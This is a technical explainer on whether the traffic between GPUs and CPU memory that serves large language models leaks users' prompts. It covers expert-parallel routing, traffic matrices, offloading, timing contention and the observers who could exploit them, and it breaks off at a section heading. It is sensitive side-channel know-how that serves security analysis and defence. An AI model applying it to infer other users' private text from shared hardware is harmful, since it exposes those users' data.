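# Privacy side channels in the data traffic between the devices that serve AI models

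## How a model is served on several devices, and what a side channel is

A side channel is a physical or timing effect of a computation that reveals information the system's designers did not mean to disclose. The time a program takes can be a side channel, and so can the amount of data it sends. Security researchers have long studied such effects in processors and encryption hardware, and more recently in the machines that serve large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots and coding assistants. Many of these models are too big for a single graphics processor (GPU), so the companies that run them spread the work over several GPUs or keep part of the model in the memory of the computer's central processor (CPU). Data then moves between these devices the whole time the model is producing a reply. The amount and timing of this traffic can depend on what the user wrote, so someone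 who shares the hardware or the network may learn something about the text from the traffic pattern without reading any of the data.

### One request, from prompt to reply

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (Ramani and Tantawi, 2026) describes the steps in processing a prompt. Software first splits the prompt into tokens, which takes little computation. The server then runs a series of forward passes, which send the tokens through the model's layers, a stack of similar stages. Each layer takes in one vector (a list of numbers) per token and outputs an updated one. Most of the computation in a layer goes into multiplying these vectors by large matrices of weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and into attention, which updates a token's vector with a weighted mix of stored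 vectors from the tokens before it.

A server handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and stores the vectors that attention will need again in a key-value (KV) cache. During decode, it produces the reply one token at a time, processing only the newest token and reading the entire cache at each step. A prompt of 1,000 tokens with a reply of 300 takes one large pass and about 300 small ones. Traffic between devices follows the same pattern, with one burst that mixes data from all the prompt's tokens, then a long run of small transfers, each tied to one token of the reply.

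Servers usually process tokens from many users' requests in each pass, because the GPU has to load the weights once per pass regardless of how many tokens are in it. Modern serving systems use continuous batching, in which a finished request leaves the batch at the end of a pass and a waiting one can join the next. A single pass may hold one user's entire prompt together with one token each from thirty other replies. The other requests add noise for anyone trying to infer a particular user's text.

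Batching also makes one user's reply come more slowly when other people's requests arrive. Ramani and Tantawi model the duration of a pass as T(X) = α + Xδ, where X is the number of active requests, α is a fixed cost, and δ is the average work that one request adds, which grows with the length of prompts and replies. Their full timing model predicted the average gap between output tokens with an error of about 5% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on one NVIDIA H100 GPU.

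### Why a model outgrows one GPU

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.78 trillion weights, which take up about 1.56 TB according to AMD (2026). AMD's MI355X GPU has 288 GiB of memory, roughly 309 GB, so the weights alone need at least six of these GPUs. AMD's set-up uses eight, with 205 GB of weights on each, and AMD estimates that a single conversation of a million tokens would add about 15 GB per GPU. NVIDIA's recipes for the same model use 16 or 32 GPUs, depending on the type of GPU.

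The KV cache can take up a lot of memory even for a much smaller model. In an example from *PipeMax* (2026), Qwen3-32B, which has about a hundredth of Kimi K3's parameters, needs about 133 GB for the cache to serve a batch of 512 requests of 1,024 tokens each.

Operators get around the limit on GPU memory by offloading or by splitting the model over several GPUs. Offloading keeps part of the model or its working data in CPU memory, and either moves it to the GPU when needed or runs that part of the computation on the CPU. vLLM's *Parallelism and Scaling*, a guide to an open-source serving program, recommends one GPU if the model fits, several GPUs in one server if it does not, and several servers only if one server is too small. Within a server, the usual method is tensor parallelism, which gives each GPU a slice of each matrix. Across servers, vLLM adds pipeline parallelism, which gives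 each server a run of consecutive layers. With either method, the amount of traffic grows with the number of tokens but does not depend on which tokens they are.

### The paths that the data takes

PCI Express (PCIe) is the general-purpose connection inside a server that joins the CPU to GPUs, network cards and other devices, and it carries offloaded data. A GPU can read and write the CPU's memory, known as host memory, by direct memory access (DMA), so the CPU does not have to copy each byte. NVLink is NVIDIA's faster connection between GPUs. Programs use it either through explicit copy commands or by reading and writing another GPU's memory directly (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025, *NVBleed*). Between servers, data crosses a network such as InfiniBand or Ethernet, often by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which the network cards move data from one machine's memory to another's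 without passing it through the CPU. NVIDIA's version, GPUDirect RDMA, lets the network card access GPU memory directly.

NVIDIA's DGX B300, a current server, holds eight GPUs with 288 GB of memory each, NVLink switches between them, and 2 to 4 TB of host memory. Its eight main network ports run at 800 gigabits per second each, or 0.8 TB/s together, and the network cards attach to the GPUs over PCIe. NVLink is much faster. NVIDIA lists a total NVLink bandwidth of 28.8 TB/s for its newer eight-GPU Rubin server. NVLink can also extend beyond a single server. NVIDIA's DGX GB300 connects 72 GPUs through NVLink switches in a rack-scale system, so exchanges that would cross the network between smaller servers can stay off the network.

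Two GPUs that look separate may still share host memory, which they reach over PCIe. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, examined a workstation with two GPUs and no NVLink. Each GPU had its own PCIe port and its own IOMMU, the unit that translates the addresses a device uses into locations in host memory, but both paths ended at the same memory controller. Two customers who each rented one of these GPUs would compute separately but still share access to host memory.

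### Mixture-of-experts models and the router

Most layers of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contain many parallel subnetworks, called experts. Each token passes through only a few of them, and which ones depends on the token. The larger model in the V4 series from DeepSeek (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion, about 3%, process any one token. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the unused experts must stay loaded in case the next token needs them, as AMD points out for Kimi K3, which uses 16 of its 896 experts per token in each MoE layer.

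The router is the part of the layer that chooses. In the notation of Li (2026), in *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models*, it computes a score s_i for each expert i from the token's vector x and keeps the k experts with the highest scores, the "top k". It then turns their scores into weights,

g_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j),

where the sum runs over the chosen experts only. The layer's output is x + Σ_i g_i E_i(x), where E_i(x) is the result of expert i.

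Mixtral, an open model from Mistral AI, has eight experts per layer and runs only two of them for each token. Suppose the router in such a layer scores the experts for one token at 0.3, 2.0, −1.1, 0.5, 1.0, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.9. Experts 2 and 5 have the highest scores and get weights of 0.73 and 0.27. For a prompt of three tokens, the router might pick experts 2 and 5, then 2 and 7, then 1 and 5. The expert-selection trace is the list of these choices for each token at each layer. The expert load is the number of tokens sent to each expert, which here is one for expert 1, two for expert 2, two for expert 5 and one for expert 7. The load holds less information than the trace because it would be the same if the three pairs came in a different order.

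Whether an outsider might see each token's experts or only the load on each expert depends on the phase. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied software that groups the prompt's tokens by expert during prefill and then runs the experts one after another, so only the load can be observed. In decode, each request has a single new token per pass, so the load reveals which experts that token used. Other people's requests in the same batch would obscure this.

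Expert parallelism places different experts on different devices. *Communicate the Change* (2026) describes two exchanges in every MoE layer. In the dispatch, the GPU responsible for a token sends the token's vector to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts. In the combine, those GPUs send their results back. For example, experts 1 to 4 might be on one GPU and experts 5 to 8 on another. If a token assigned to the first GPU needs experts 2 and 5, its vector has to be sent to the second GPU, but if it needs experts 1 and 2, it stays on the first. The traffic between the GPUs therefore depends on the router's choices, which depend on the text.

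In the early layers of DeepSeek-V4, the choice of experts is tied even more directly to the text. A fixed hash function of the token's ID number picks the experts, so the same token always goes to the same ones. But an MoE model does not have to use expert parallelism. In AMD's set-up for Kimi K3, every GPU holds a slice of every expert, so the choice of expert does not determine which GPU a token goes to.

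### Side channels, covert channels and contention

Contention is the slowdown that one program causes another when both use the same link, memory or controller. An outsider can use it to measure traffic without having access to that traffic. Zhang and colleagues did this on NVLink with a program that repeatedly sends a fixed amount of its own data over a shared link and times each transfer. The transfers take longer while someone else's data is passing. The researchers also used performance counters, which are running totals that the hardware keeps so that developers can tune their programs. Some of NVIDIA's NVLink counters add up the bytes of all programs on a shared link. Neither method shows the observer the content of the data.

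A covert channel uses the same kind of effect on purpose, so that two cooperating programs can communicate where the system's rules should keep them apart. In the one that Song and colleagues built, the sender writes a burst of data across many pages of host memory to signal a 1 and pauses to signal a 0, while the receiver, on another GPU, times its own reads. The sender in a covert channel can make its signal as strong and regular as the hardware allows, whereas the victim of a side channel does not cooperate, and its traffic depends on the work it is doing. A working covert channel is therefore evidence that two programs share hardware that carries a signal, but only weak evidence that a model's ordinary traffic reveals anything.

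Both are different from reading the data. Someone who can read a GPU's memory gets the text, or the vectors computed from it, without having to infer anything. The same is true of someone who can change the serving software to record the router's choices. In the preparatory stage of their work, Ding and colleagues recorded the true expert choices for public texts in this way and trained a model on the records to infer private information from such choices. They used side channels only for the attack itself. Experiments on recorded choices can show how much the choices reveal, but not whether an outsider could obtain them.

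### Four observers

A co-tenant is another customer or user whose programs run on the same physical machine. The published attacks differ in what they assume a co-tenant can do. Song and colleagues assume one with a single GPU, no administrator rights and no access to performance counters, who only times reads of its own memory. Zhang and colleagues consider two attackers. One is inside the same virtual machine (VM, a software-isolated computer within the physical one) as the victim and can cause contention on a shared NVLink. The other is in a different VM, cannot cause contention, and has to rely on the counters. NVIDIA has released a driver patch that can restrict access to the counters, but a cloud customer who can choose the driver version in their own VM may install an older one. Ding and colleagues assume that the attacker can read the counters when the model runs on a GPU, and that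 the attacker runs on the same core as the victim and shares its copy of the model software when the model runs on a CPU.

Another user of the same service has much less access. They run no program on the machine, control only the prompts they send, and can measure only the replies and their timing. But their requests share batches with other people's, and by the formula for T(X), their own waiting time weakly reflects how busy the server is. The co-tenant that Song and colleagues describe has a program on the machine but cannot send the model requests.

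The operator of the machine controls its operating system, its drivers and where each workload runs. vLLM's cluster script starts its containers without administrator rights, which blocks access to the counters, but the operator can lift that restriction. An operator can ordinarily read the prompts in memory, so a side channel would reveal nothing more. Side channels start to matter under confidential computing, where hardware encrypts and isolates a workload so that the operator cannot read it. The operator may then see only the sizes and times of transfers.

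Someone on the data-centre network, such as an intruder who controls a switch, can record which servers exchange packets and the size and timing of those packets. They cannot see traffic on PCIe or NVLink inside a server from there. The vLLM project warns that its traffic between servers is unencrypted and tells users to keep it on a private network segment. An intruder on that segment could read the data directly, so for this observer too the side channel matters only once the operator has encrypted the traffic.

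### The argument in four premises

The argument that this traffic endangers users' privacy has four premises:

1. The traffic between devices depends on the user's text.
2. That dependence reveals something private.
3. An outsider can observe the traffic, or some effect of it.
4. Present protections do not remove what the outsider can observe.

The conclusion follows only if all four premises hold for the same deployment and the same observer, and a premise can hold for one observer and fail for another. If a model fits inside one server, someone on the network cannot see the traffic between its GPUs, but a co-tenant on that server may share a link or a memory controller with it. Encrypting the packets between servers hides their contents from an intruder on the network but not their sizes, and it does not affect a co-tenant who times reads of host memory. Restricting the performance counters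 removes the only instrument available to an attacker in a different VM, but the operator can turn them back on.

How much an observer can learn from the traffic depends on the deployment as much as on the observer. A longer prompt moves more data in any model, but traffic depends on the router's choices only with something like expert parallelism, which AMD's way of splitting Kimi K3 doesn't use. What the traffic reveals also varies, from the length of a reply to, perhaps, its words. Song and colleagues could infer reply lengths from a model whose offloading sent data to host memory in a steady stream, but when a production serving system sent it in bursts, the traffic stayed below what they could detect.

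## How expert-parallel traffic depends on the text

Expert parallelism is the clearest case of traffic between devices depending on the user's text, because the router determines which GPUs each token's vector goes to.

### One layer, step by step

In the arrangement that DeepSeek uses, each token's vector sits on a single GPU, its home GPU, between MoE layers. At the start of an MoE layer, each GPU runs its own copy of the router to choose k experts for each token it holds. Kempner Institute's *Expert parallelism* describes the steps that follow. The GPU lists every pair of a token and a chosen expert, then sorts the list by the GPU that holds the expert, so that entries with the same destination are adjacent in memory. The GPUs then exchange counts of how many entries each will receive from every other GPU. In the dispatch, they send the vectors, and a separate message carries the ID numbers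 of the experts that should process them. Each receiving GPU sorts the vectors by expert and runs its experts on them. In the combine, the GPUs return the results to the tokens' home GPUs, which add them up using the router's weights.

Programmers call this kind of exchange, in which every GPU may send a different amount of data to every other GPU, an all-to-all. The GPUs have to exchange counts before the data because no GPU can work out alone how much it will receive. According to Doubleword's engineering post *Anatomy of a high-performance EP kernel*, an expert might receive a thousand tokens in one pass and none in the next, and the number isn't known until every other GPU has run its router.

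### The traffic matrix

The traffic matrix lists how many bytes each GPU sends to each other GPU in one exchange. Let V be the size of one token's vector in bytes. In the dispatch, GPU i sends GPU j

The traffic that GPU i sends to GPU j is B_ij = V × (number of pairs (t, e) with token t on GPU i, expert e on GPU j, and e among the k experts chosen for t), where V is the amount of data sent per pair.

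The diagonal entries B_ii count vectors that stay on their home GPU and never cross a link. The combine step has the same counts in the opposite direction, since GPU j returns one result to GPU i for each vector it received from GPU i.

All the entries, including the diagonal, add up to V times the number of tokens times k. This total depends on the length of the text but not on its words. The words affect how the total divides among the GPUs and how much stays on the diagonal.

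If the software sends a GPU only one copy of a token's vector, even when several of the token's experts are there, the formula changes to

B_ij = V × (number of tokens on GPU i with at least one chosen expert on GPU j).

The entry no longer shows how many of a token's experts are on GPU j. But the total number of copies now depends on the words too, because each token needs one copy for every GPU that holds any of its eight experts, which can be anywhere from one to eight GPUs.

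### Two tokens, eight experts and four GPUs

Suppose GPU 1 holds experts 1 and 2, GPU 2 holds 3 and 4, GPU 3 holds 5 and 6, and GPU 4 holds 7 and 8. The router picks two experts per token. Token A is on GPU 1 and token B is on GPU 3. If the router picks experts 3 and 4 for A and experts 3 and 8 for B, GPU 1 sends two copies of A's vector to GPU 2, while GPU 3 sends one copy of B's vector to GPU 2 and one to GPU 4. All other entries of the traffic matrix are zero. The table compares this case with two others.

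| Experts for A | Experts for B | Load on experts 3, 4, 8 | Copies from GPU 1 to GPUs 2, 4 | Copies from GPU 3 to GPUs 2, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 3 and 8 | 2, 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 3 and 8 | 3 and 4 | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 4 and 8 | 1, 2, 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

The two left-hand columns contain the expert-selection trace. In the middle row, tokens A and B have swapped experts. The expert load stays the same, but the traffic matrix changes because the tokens are on different GPUs. In the bottom row, B uses expert 4 instead of expert 3. The load changes, but the traffic matrix stays the same because both experts are on GPU 2. The trace and the placement of tokens and experts determine the load and the matrix, but neither the load nor the matrix determines the other.

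The router could pick any of 28 pairs of experts for token A. These pairs fall into 10 groups based on the traffic matrix: four in which both experts are on the same GPU, and six in which they are on different GPUs. If each GPU receives at most one copy of A's vector, only seven groups are left. For example, experts 3 and 4 now produce the same traffic as experts 1 and 3, since in both cases a single copy goes to GPU 2.

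The traffic reveals even less when a GPU holds several tokens. If A and B were both on GPU 1, then in the top row of the table GPU 1 would send three copies to GPU 2 and one to GPU 4, and an observer could not tell which token needed GPU 4. An observer who can measure only how much each GPU receives also cannot tell which GPU sent the copies. In all three rows, GPU 2 receives three copies and GPU 4 receives one.

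### The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters and vectors of 7,168 numbers. It has 58 MoE layers, each with 256 experts that the router chooses from and one shared expert that processes every token, and k is 8. In training, DeepSeek sent the vectors out at one byte per number and the results back at two, so V is 7,168 bytes and a token's eight copies total 57,344 bytes per layer. Over all 58 layers, each token sends about 3.3 MB out and 6.7 MB back. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that an open-source deployment on 96 GPUs produced 22,300 output tokens per second for each eight-GPU server. At 3.3 MB per token, this would mean about 74 GB of dispatch traffic per second per server.

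For prefill, DeepSeek spreads the experts over 32 GPUs in four servers. Each token's vector goes to eight experts, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens produces 8,000 copies in each layer, or 250 per GPU if the experts are equally popular. A vector crosses the network only once per destination server, even if several of its experts are there, and the GPUs in that server then pass it on over NVLink. If the choices were evenly spread, the probability that a token needs at least one expert on any given other server would be about 1 − (3/4)^8, or 90%. The traffic between servers would therefore change little from one text to another, and the differences between texts would show up more clearly on NVLink, inside each server.

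For decode, DeepSeek uses 320 GPUs and puts one expert on each, so the destination GPU identifies the expert. A token is hidden only by the other tokens in its batch. The report puts the usual batch at no more than 256 tokens per expert. DeepSeek treats the shared expert as a ninth choice, so the group processes at most about 256 × 320 / 9 ≈ 9,100 tokens at once, or 28 per GPU, and in decode these come from different requests. A GPU's row in the traffic matrix would show which experts its 28 tokens needed, but not which token went to which expert. The average entry would be only 0.8 copies, so one user's token could still change the row noticeably.

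DeepSeek-V3's router also limits each token to experts on at most four servers, which reduces network traffic in training. DeepSeek dropped this limit for V4, so a token's experts can be on any number of servers.

### How imbalance turns into delay

Someone who cannot count bytes may still be able to time an exchange. An all-to-all finishes only when every GPU has received all its data, so its duration depends mainly on the GPU that receives the most. In the example with four GPUs, an even spread would give each GPU one copy, but GPU 2 receives three, so the exchange takes roughly three times as long as a balanced one.

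Ma, Du and Chen give a formula for this in *MoE-GPS*, a 2025 workshop paper. With N GPUs and perfect balance, each GPU starts with 1/N of the tokens and sends all but 1/N of those to other GPUs, or (N − 1)/N² of all the tokens. If the most popular expert receives s times the average, the communication time grows in proportion to (N − 1)s/N². The researchers measured s for Mixtral on texts of 512 tokens and found 1.39 for MMLU, a set of exam questions, and 1.99 for SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews. On four GPUs, the formula gives 26% of the tokens for the exam questions and 37% for the film reviews, compared with 19% under perfect balance. These percentages are estimates, because the formula only models how long the exchange takes.

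The link between imbalance and measured time comes from Ma, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Overhead in Dispatch Operations*. Their tool, DODOCO, logs how many tokens each GPU sends to each other GPU at every MoE layer. They summarise the imbalance with the Gini coefficient,

G = Σ_j (2j − P − 1) c_(j) / (P Σ_j c_j),

where P is the number of GPUs and c_(1) ≤ … ≤ c_(P) are the amounts that the GPUs receive, in increasing order. G is 0 if every GPU receives the same amount and approaches 1 if one GPU receives everything. In the four-GPU example the amounts are 0, 0, 1 and 3, and G is 10/16, or about 0.63. Across six kinds of input on 16 H100 GPUs, G predicted the median dispatch time with a correlation of at least 0.99 within each of the five models tested. For the slowest 1% of exchanges the correlation was at least 0.76, so rare delays also have other causes.

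These exchanges are short. Triton Distributed's *Low-Latency All-to-All V2 (EP)* reports about 76 microseconds for a dispatch and 126 microseconds for a combine on eight H800 GPUs, with DeepSeek-V3's vector size and 128 tokens per GPU. Ma and colleagues used much larger batches, and the slowest 1% of their dispatches took at least about 1.2 milliseconds within one server and 18 milliseconds across eight servers. An observer would have to detect differences smaller than these times.

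The delay also affects other people's requests. All the GPUs in an expert-parallel group synchronise between MoE layers, and a GPU with no requests runs dummy passes to keep up. According to vLLM, one heavy prefill request can therefore delay the whole group. But the duration of an exchange depends on how much the busiest GPU received, not on which GPU it was, so all three cases in the table would take the same time.

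### What real text does to the load

In *Patterns behind Chaos*, Yu, Guan and colleagues (2025) recorded expert-selection traces from DeepSeek-V3, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2, which have 235 billion to about one trillion parameters. They analysed more than 24,000 requests and have published over 70,000 traces. In one layer of Llama 4, some experts received more than 16 times the average number of tokens. A few of these were popular in all 57 subjects of the MMLU exam questions, while others were popular only in certain subjects. When they gave the model the same questions in Chinese, five or six experts were again popular across subjects, but only two of them were among the popular experts for English. The load therefore depends on the language of a text as well as its subject.

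Expert choices also persist during a request. About 60% of the five most popular experts in decode were also among the five most popular in prefill, and in the higher layers a token tends to use the same experts as the token before it. Someone watching the traffic during a long reply would therefore get many related observations of one request.

*Scaling Multi-Node Mixture-of-Experts Inference Using Expert Activation Patterns* (2026) shows that expert load alone can reveal which dataset a text came from. The researchers collected traces from over 100,000 requests to Llama 4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. The requests came from seven datasets of mathematics problems, programming tasks, chats and texts to summarise. For each layer, the researchers trained a simple classifier to identify the dataset from the number of prefill tokens each expert received. Average accuracy across layers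 was 98.9% for Qwen3, 98.4% for DeepSeek-V3 and 94.4% for Maverick, compared with about 14% for guessing.

This is strong evidence that the load depends on the kind of text, but the test was easy. The researchers used raw counts, which add up to k times the length of the prompt, so the classifier could use length as well as content, and the datasets also differ in format. The researchers logged the counts inside the serving software, one request at a time, whereas an outsider would see the traffic of a mixed batch. Identifying which dataset a prompt came from is also much easier than recovering its words.

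In the same traces, Qwen3 had the most balanced load of the three models, yet the dataset could be identified most accurately from its load. Its busiest expert rarely received more than six to eight times its even share of tokens. In Maverick, one expert received more than 80 times its even share on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, because most tokens in that layer went to it. Load reveals information about a text when it differs between texts, which can happen even when tokens are spread fairly evenly across experts. An expert that is popular for every text slows the exchange down but reveals nothing about a particular user.

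### Artificial tokens load the experts differently

Engineers often test all-to-all exchanges with random token IDs because real text is awkward to supply in a benchmark. Ma and colleagues used DODOCO to check whether random tokens are a good substitute. They ran five open models with 16 to 35 billion parameters on random tokens, English Wikipedia and four other kinds of input. All five models spread Wikipedia text more evenly than random tokens. For DeepSeek-MoE-16B, G was 0.235 with random tokens and 0.105 with Wikipedia text. The busiest GPU received about twice the average with random tokens, but was within about 30% of the average with Wikipedia text. Testing with random tokens overstated G by a factor of 2.35 for Nemotron-30B but only 1.02 for Qwen3.5-35B.

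Shuffling the Wikipedia tokens, which keeps the frequency of each token but destroys their order, made the load at least as uneven as random tokens did. The researchers also replaced every token with another according to a fixed table, which keeps the repeated patterns of the text but changes the words. The load was then no longer more even than with random tokens in the four models where real text had clearly made it so. Random tokens drawn with frequencies similar to those of real language made the load even more uneven. Routing therefore depends on which words occur and on their order, which supports the first premise. It also means that a side-channel experiment on random tokens could overestimate how uneven the traffic of real users is.

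Increasing the number of GPUs from 4 or 8 to 32 changed the ratio between the most popular expert and the average by at most 5%, because adding GPUs does not change which experts the router picks. For the two models that Ma and colleagues examined most closely, batches of 64 to 2,048 sequences gave almost the same G. This suggests that most of the imbalance comes from a model's general preference for certain experts, since differences between individual texts would tend to average out in a larger batch. The models in this study are much smaller than DeepSeek-V3 and use a different method to balance the load in training, and Ma and colleagues do not claim that the results carry over to it.

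### Shared experts, replicas and rebalancing

Operators try to remove this imbalance, which NVIDIA's *Scaling Expert Parallelism in TensorRT-LLM* treats as inherent to large MoE models. Their methods change the traffic an outsider could observe, so the premise that traffic depends on the text has to hold in systems that use them.

A shared expert processes every token. If each GPU has its own copy, the shared expert adds no traffic. If the system sends tokens to it, as DeepSeek does in decode, it adds one copy of each token to the traffic, whatever the text. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) describes Waterfill, a method for the open-source serving program SGLang. Waterfill counts the tokens already on their way to each GPU and gives more of the shared expert's work to the GPUs with fewer. This evens out the load, which weakens the timing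 signal, but it also makes the destination of the shared expert's work depend on the router's choices for the rest of the batch, and therefore on the text.

Replication puts copies of popular experts on several GPUs. SGLang can pick one of the copies at random for each token, which adds noise to the traffic matrix. An observer who knows which GPUs hold each expert can remove much of this noise by adding up the traffic to all copies of an expert, at least where each GPU holds only one expert. The random choice doesn't protect experts that have a single copy.

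SGLang's other option, LPLB, calculates a new split for each batch. For every layer, it divides each expert's tokens among that expert's copies so that the busiest GPU receives as few tokens as possible. This minimises the delay from the busiest GPU, but makes the split depend on the batch. LPLB raised DeepSeek-V3's throughput by 0.8% to 7.3% on 16 GPUs with 16 or 32 extra copies. It can only remove imbalance left by the placement of the copies, so these gains show that the load still varied from batch to batch.

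Rebalancing moves or copies experts at intervals, such as every ten minutes in DeepSeek's example, based on past load. An observer would have to work out the placement again after each change, but between changes the traffic depends on the text as before. Rebalancing compensates for the average popularity of the experts, but the current batch still differs from that average, and this difference carries information about the current texts. LMSYS reports that little imbalance remains when batches are huge and the requests very diverse. It finds the most imbalance to correct in medium-sized services whose users ask about related topics. An outsider would probably learn least from the traffic of a large public chatbot and more from that of a small specialised service.

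### Fixed-size buffers and tensor parallelism

Software can also avoid variable sizes. Doubleword describes how a GPU expecting an unknown number of tokens can either exchange the exact counts first or reserve enough memory for the worst case. Reserving memory makes the traffic constant only if the sender always transmits the whole block, including the part it hasn't filled. In DeepSeek's decode layout, a GPU with 28 tokens would then have to send 28 vectors to each of 320 GPUs, for a total of 8,960 instead of about 252. This is about 36 times as much traffic, which limits padding as a defence.

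Another form of padding adds less data by filling every GPU's data only up to the size of the largest in the current exchange. *Scaling Multi-Node Mixture-of-Experts Inference Using Expert Activation Patterns* reports that a better placement of experts reduced message size by up to 20% but communication time by only 9%, because the all-to-all software pads data this way. This padding would prevent an observer from comparing the GPUs' loads by the total each one sends. The padded size would still depend on the text, because it is set by the largest load in the batch.

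Expert parallelism can also use an all-gather instead of an all-to-all of this kind. One configuration of AWS Neuron, Amazon's software for its own AI chips, does this. The all-gather gives every device in the group the vectors of all the tokens, and each device can then run its own experts on the tokens routed to them. The size of this exchange depends only on the number of tokens, although a device whose experts receive more tokens may still take longer to compute. The first premise therefore does not hold for the traffic in this design, even though the experts are on different devices.

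Tensor parallelism has the same property. Each GPU computes a partial result for every token, and the GPUs then add these together. The senders, the receivers and the amount of data are all fixed before the pass begins, as *Anatomy of a high-performance EP kernel* points out for every kind of parallelism except expert parallelism. With vectors of 7,168 two-byte numbers, a GPU contributes 14.3 MB to one such sum for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. An observer could learn only the prompt's length from this traffic.

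## How offloading traffic between CPU and GPU depends on the text

Offloading causes three kinds of transfers between the CPU's memory and the GPU. Fixed transfers are the same at every step, whatever the user wrote, as when the GPU loads the weights of every layer for each new token. Length-dependent transfers grow with the number of tokens in the conversation, as when the KV cache is kept in host memory. Content-dependent transfers depend on the text itself, as when the GPU fetches an expert that the router has selected. A system can produce more than one kind, and some techniques that speed up offloading turn fixed or length-dependent transfers into content-dependent ones.

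### Streaming whole layers

OPT-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, needs more than 60 GiB of memory at 16 bits per weight, while the RTX 5090, a top consumer GPU, has 32 GiB. Hugging Face's Accelerate software keeps as many layers as it can on the GPU and copies each of the others from host memory when the model reaches it. Sugiura, Tokusashi and Matsutani (2026), in *Layer-wise CPU-GPU Scheduling for LLM Inference on Memory-Limited Consumer GPUs*, measured this on a desktop computer that handled one request at a time. Copying a layer took 79.8 ms from ordinary memory and 28.2 ms from pinned memory, which the operating system keeps in place so that the GPU can read it directly. Transfers took 98% of decode time regardless of the reply's length.

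Their own method has the CPU compute x layers while the weights of y other layers travel to the GPU. The GPU computes a layer over 100 times faster than the CPU does, but in decode the CPU can finish a layer before PCIe could deliver that layer's weights to the GPU. If the CPU needs time c per layer and transferring one layer's weights takes time w, the program picks x and y so that cx and wy are as nearly equal as possible. It does this once, from timings taken in advance, so the schedule does not depend on the text. OPT-30B ran 3.5 times faster this way than with Accelerate.

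In both designs the weights cross from host memory to the GPU and do not return, because the host keeps its own copy. When the work switches between processors, a small vector also crosses, which takes about 0.005 ms. Each pass moves the same amount of data for any text, but there is one pass per output token, so someone who could count the passes would learn the length of the reply. With Accelerate, transfers took between 86% and 98% of prefill time, and this share fell as prompts got longer because the GPU computed for longer between transfers.

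An MoE model can work this way too. *FluxMoE* (2026) describes a system that prepares the next layer's experts in the fixed order of the layers, without predicting which ones the router will choose. It loads some experts from compressed copies in GPU memory and others from host memory. The router's choices still depend on the text, but they do not affect what crosses the link.

### Attention data that grows with the conversation

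*FlexGen* (2023) introduced a system that can place the weights, the KV cache and the vectors passed between layers in GPU memory, in CPU memory or on disk. The cache grows with the number of tokens, by about 254 KB per token in the earlier example of Qwen3-32B. If the whole cache is in CPU memory and the GPU reads it back for every new token, a conversation of 1,000 tokens moves 254 MB per step and one of 10,000 tokens moves 2.5 GB. At 25 GB/s, these transfers would take about 10 ms and 100 ms. The GPU also writes 254 KB to CPU memory for each new token. An observer could track the length of a conversation from these transfers, but two conversations of the same length would look the same.

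Later systems avoid reading the whole cache back. In *HybridGen* (2026), which builds on FlexGen, the CPU computes the attention scores for the tokens whose data is in host memory and gathers those tokens' stored vectors. The GPU does the same for its own tokens and merges the results. During the run, a controller adjusts how many tokens the CPU handles, so the traffic need not follow the length of the text exactly.

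*InfiniGen* (2024) describes a system that predicts which earlier tokens will matter most in the next attention step and loads only their entries from host memory. Which tokens matter depends on the text's content, so the data transferred does too.

### Fetching experts on demand

Experts make up 45.1 billion of Mixtral's 46.7 billion parameters, so they are the natural part to offload. Eliseev and Mazur (2023), in *Fast Inference of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Offloading*, explain why this is harder than streaming layers. An ordinary model runs its layers in a fixed order, so a program can load the next layer while the current one is running. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router picks the experts just before they are needed, so the program can't be sure earlier which ones to load.

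Their system reduces the wait in two ways. First, it caches the most recently used experts of each layer in GPU memory, two per layer on a GPU with 12 GB and four on one with 16 GB. If a token needs a cached expert (a hit), the GPU can use it at once. Otherwise (a miss), the GPU has to wait for a copy from host memory. Second, the system prefetches experts, which means loading them before the router has selected them. After loading the current layer's experts, it applies the next layer's router to the current vectors and loads the one or two most likely choices. The prediction is often right because each layer only adds to a token's vector, so the vector changes little from one layer to the next. If the prediction is wrong, the system loads the right expert later, and the model's output does not change.

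The traffic consists of expert weights going from host memory to the GPU, each expert in a single block of the same size. If host memory is too small for the whole model, the program also copies the least recently used expert back to it, so a miss can send a block in each direction. The number and timing of the blocks depend on which experts the router picks, and therefore on the text. Block size can also depend on the text. For example, HOBBIT, one of the systems listed in *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading* (2026), loads less critical experts at lower precision, and so in smaller blocks.

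The experts a model needs are often missing from the cache. Lin, He and Chen (2025), in *In-depth Analysis on Caching and Pre-fetching in Mixture of Experts Offloading*, recorded every expert choice and cache entry while Mixtral answered a request to introduce itself in 50 words. When the cache held four of each layer's eight experts, it contained 58.2% of the experts needed. Keeping the most frequently used experts instead of the most recently used raised this to 59.8%. Both rates are only a little better than the 50% expected from a random choice of four. *Accelerating Mixture-of-Expert Inference with Adaptive Expert Split Mechanism* (2025) reports hit rates of 33% to 44% for caches that hold 20 of each layer's 60 experts, where chance would give 33%.

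Lin and colleagues also found that the same popular experts recurred throughout the reply, often at long intervals. They suggest this reflects similarity of meaning within the text more than closeness between tokens. If so, the pattern of hits and misses carries information about the subject of a text as well as its latest words. However, their evidence is one short reply from one model.

### What a cache miss costs

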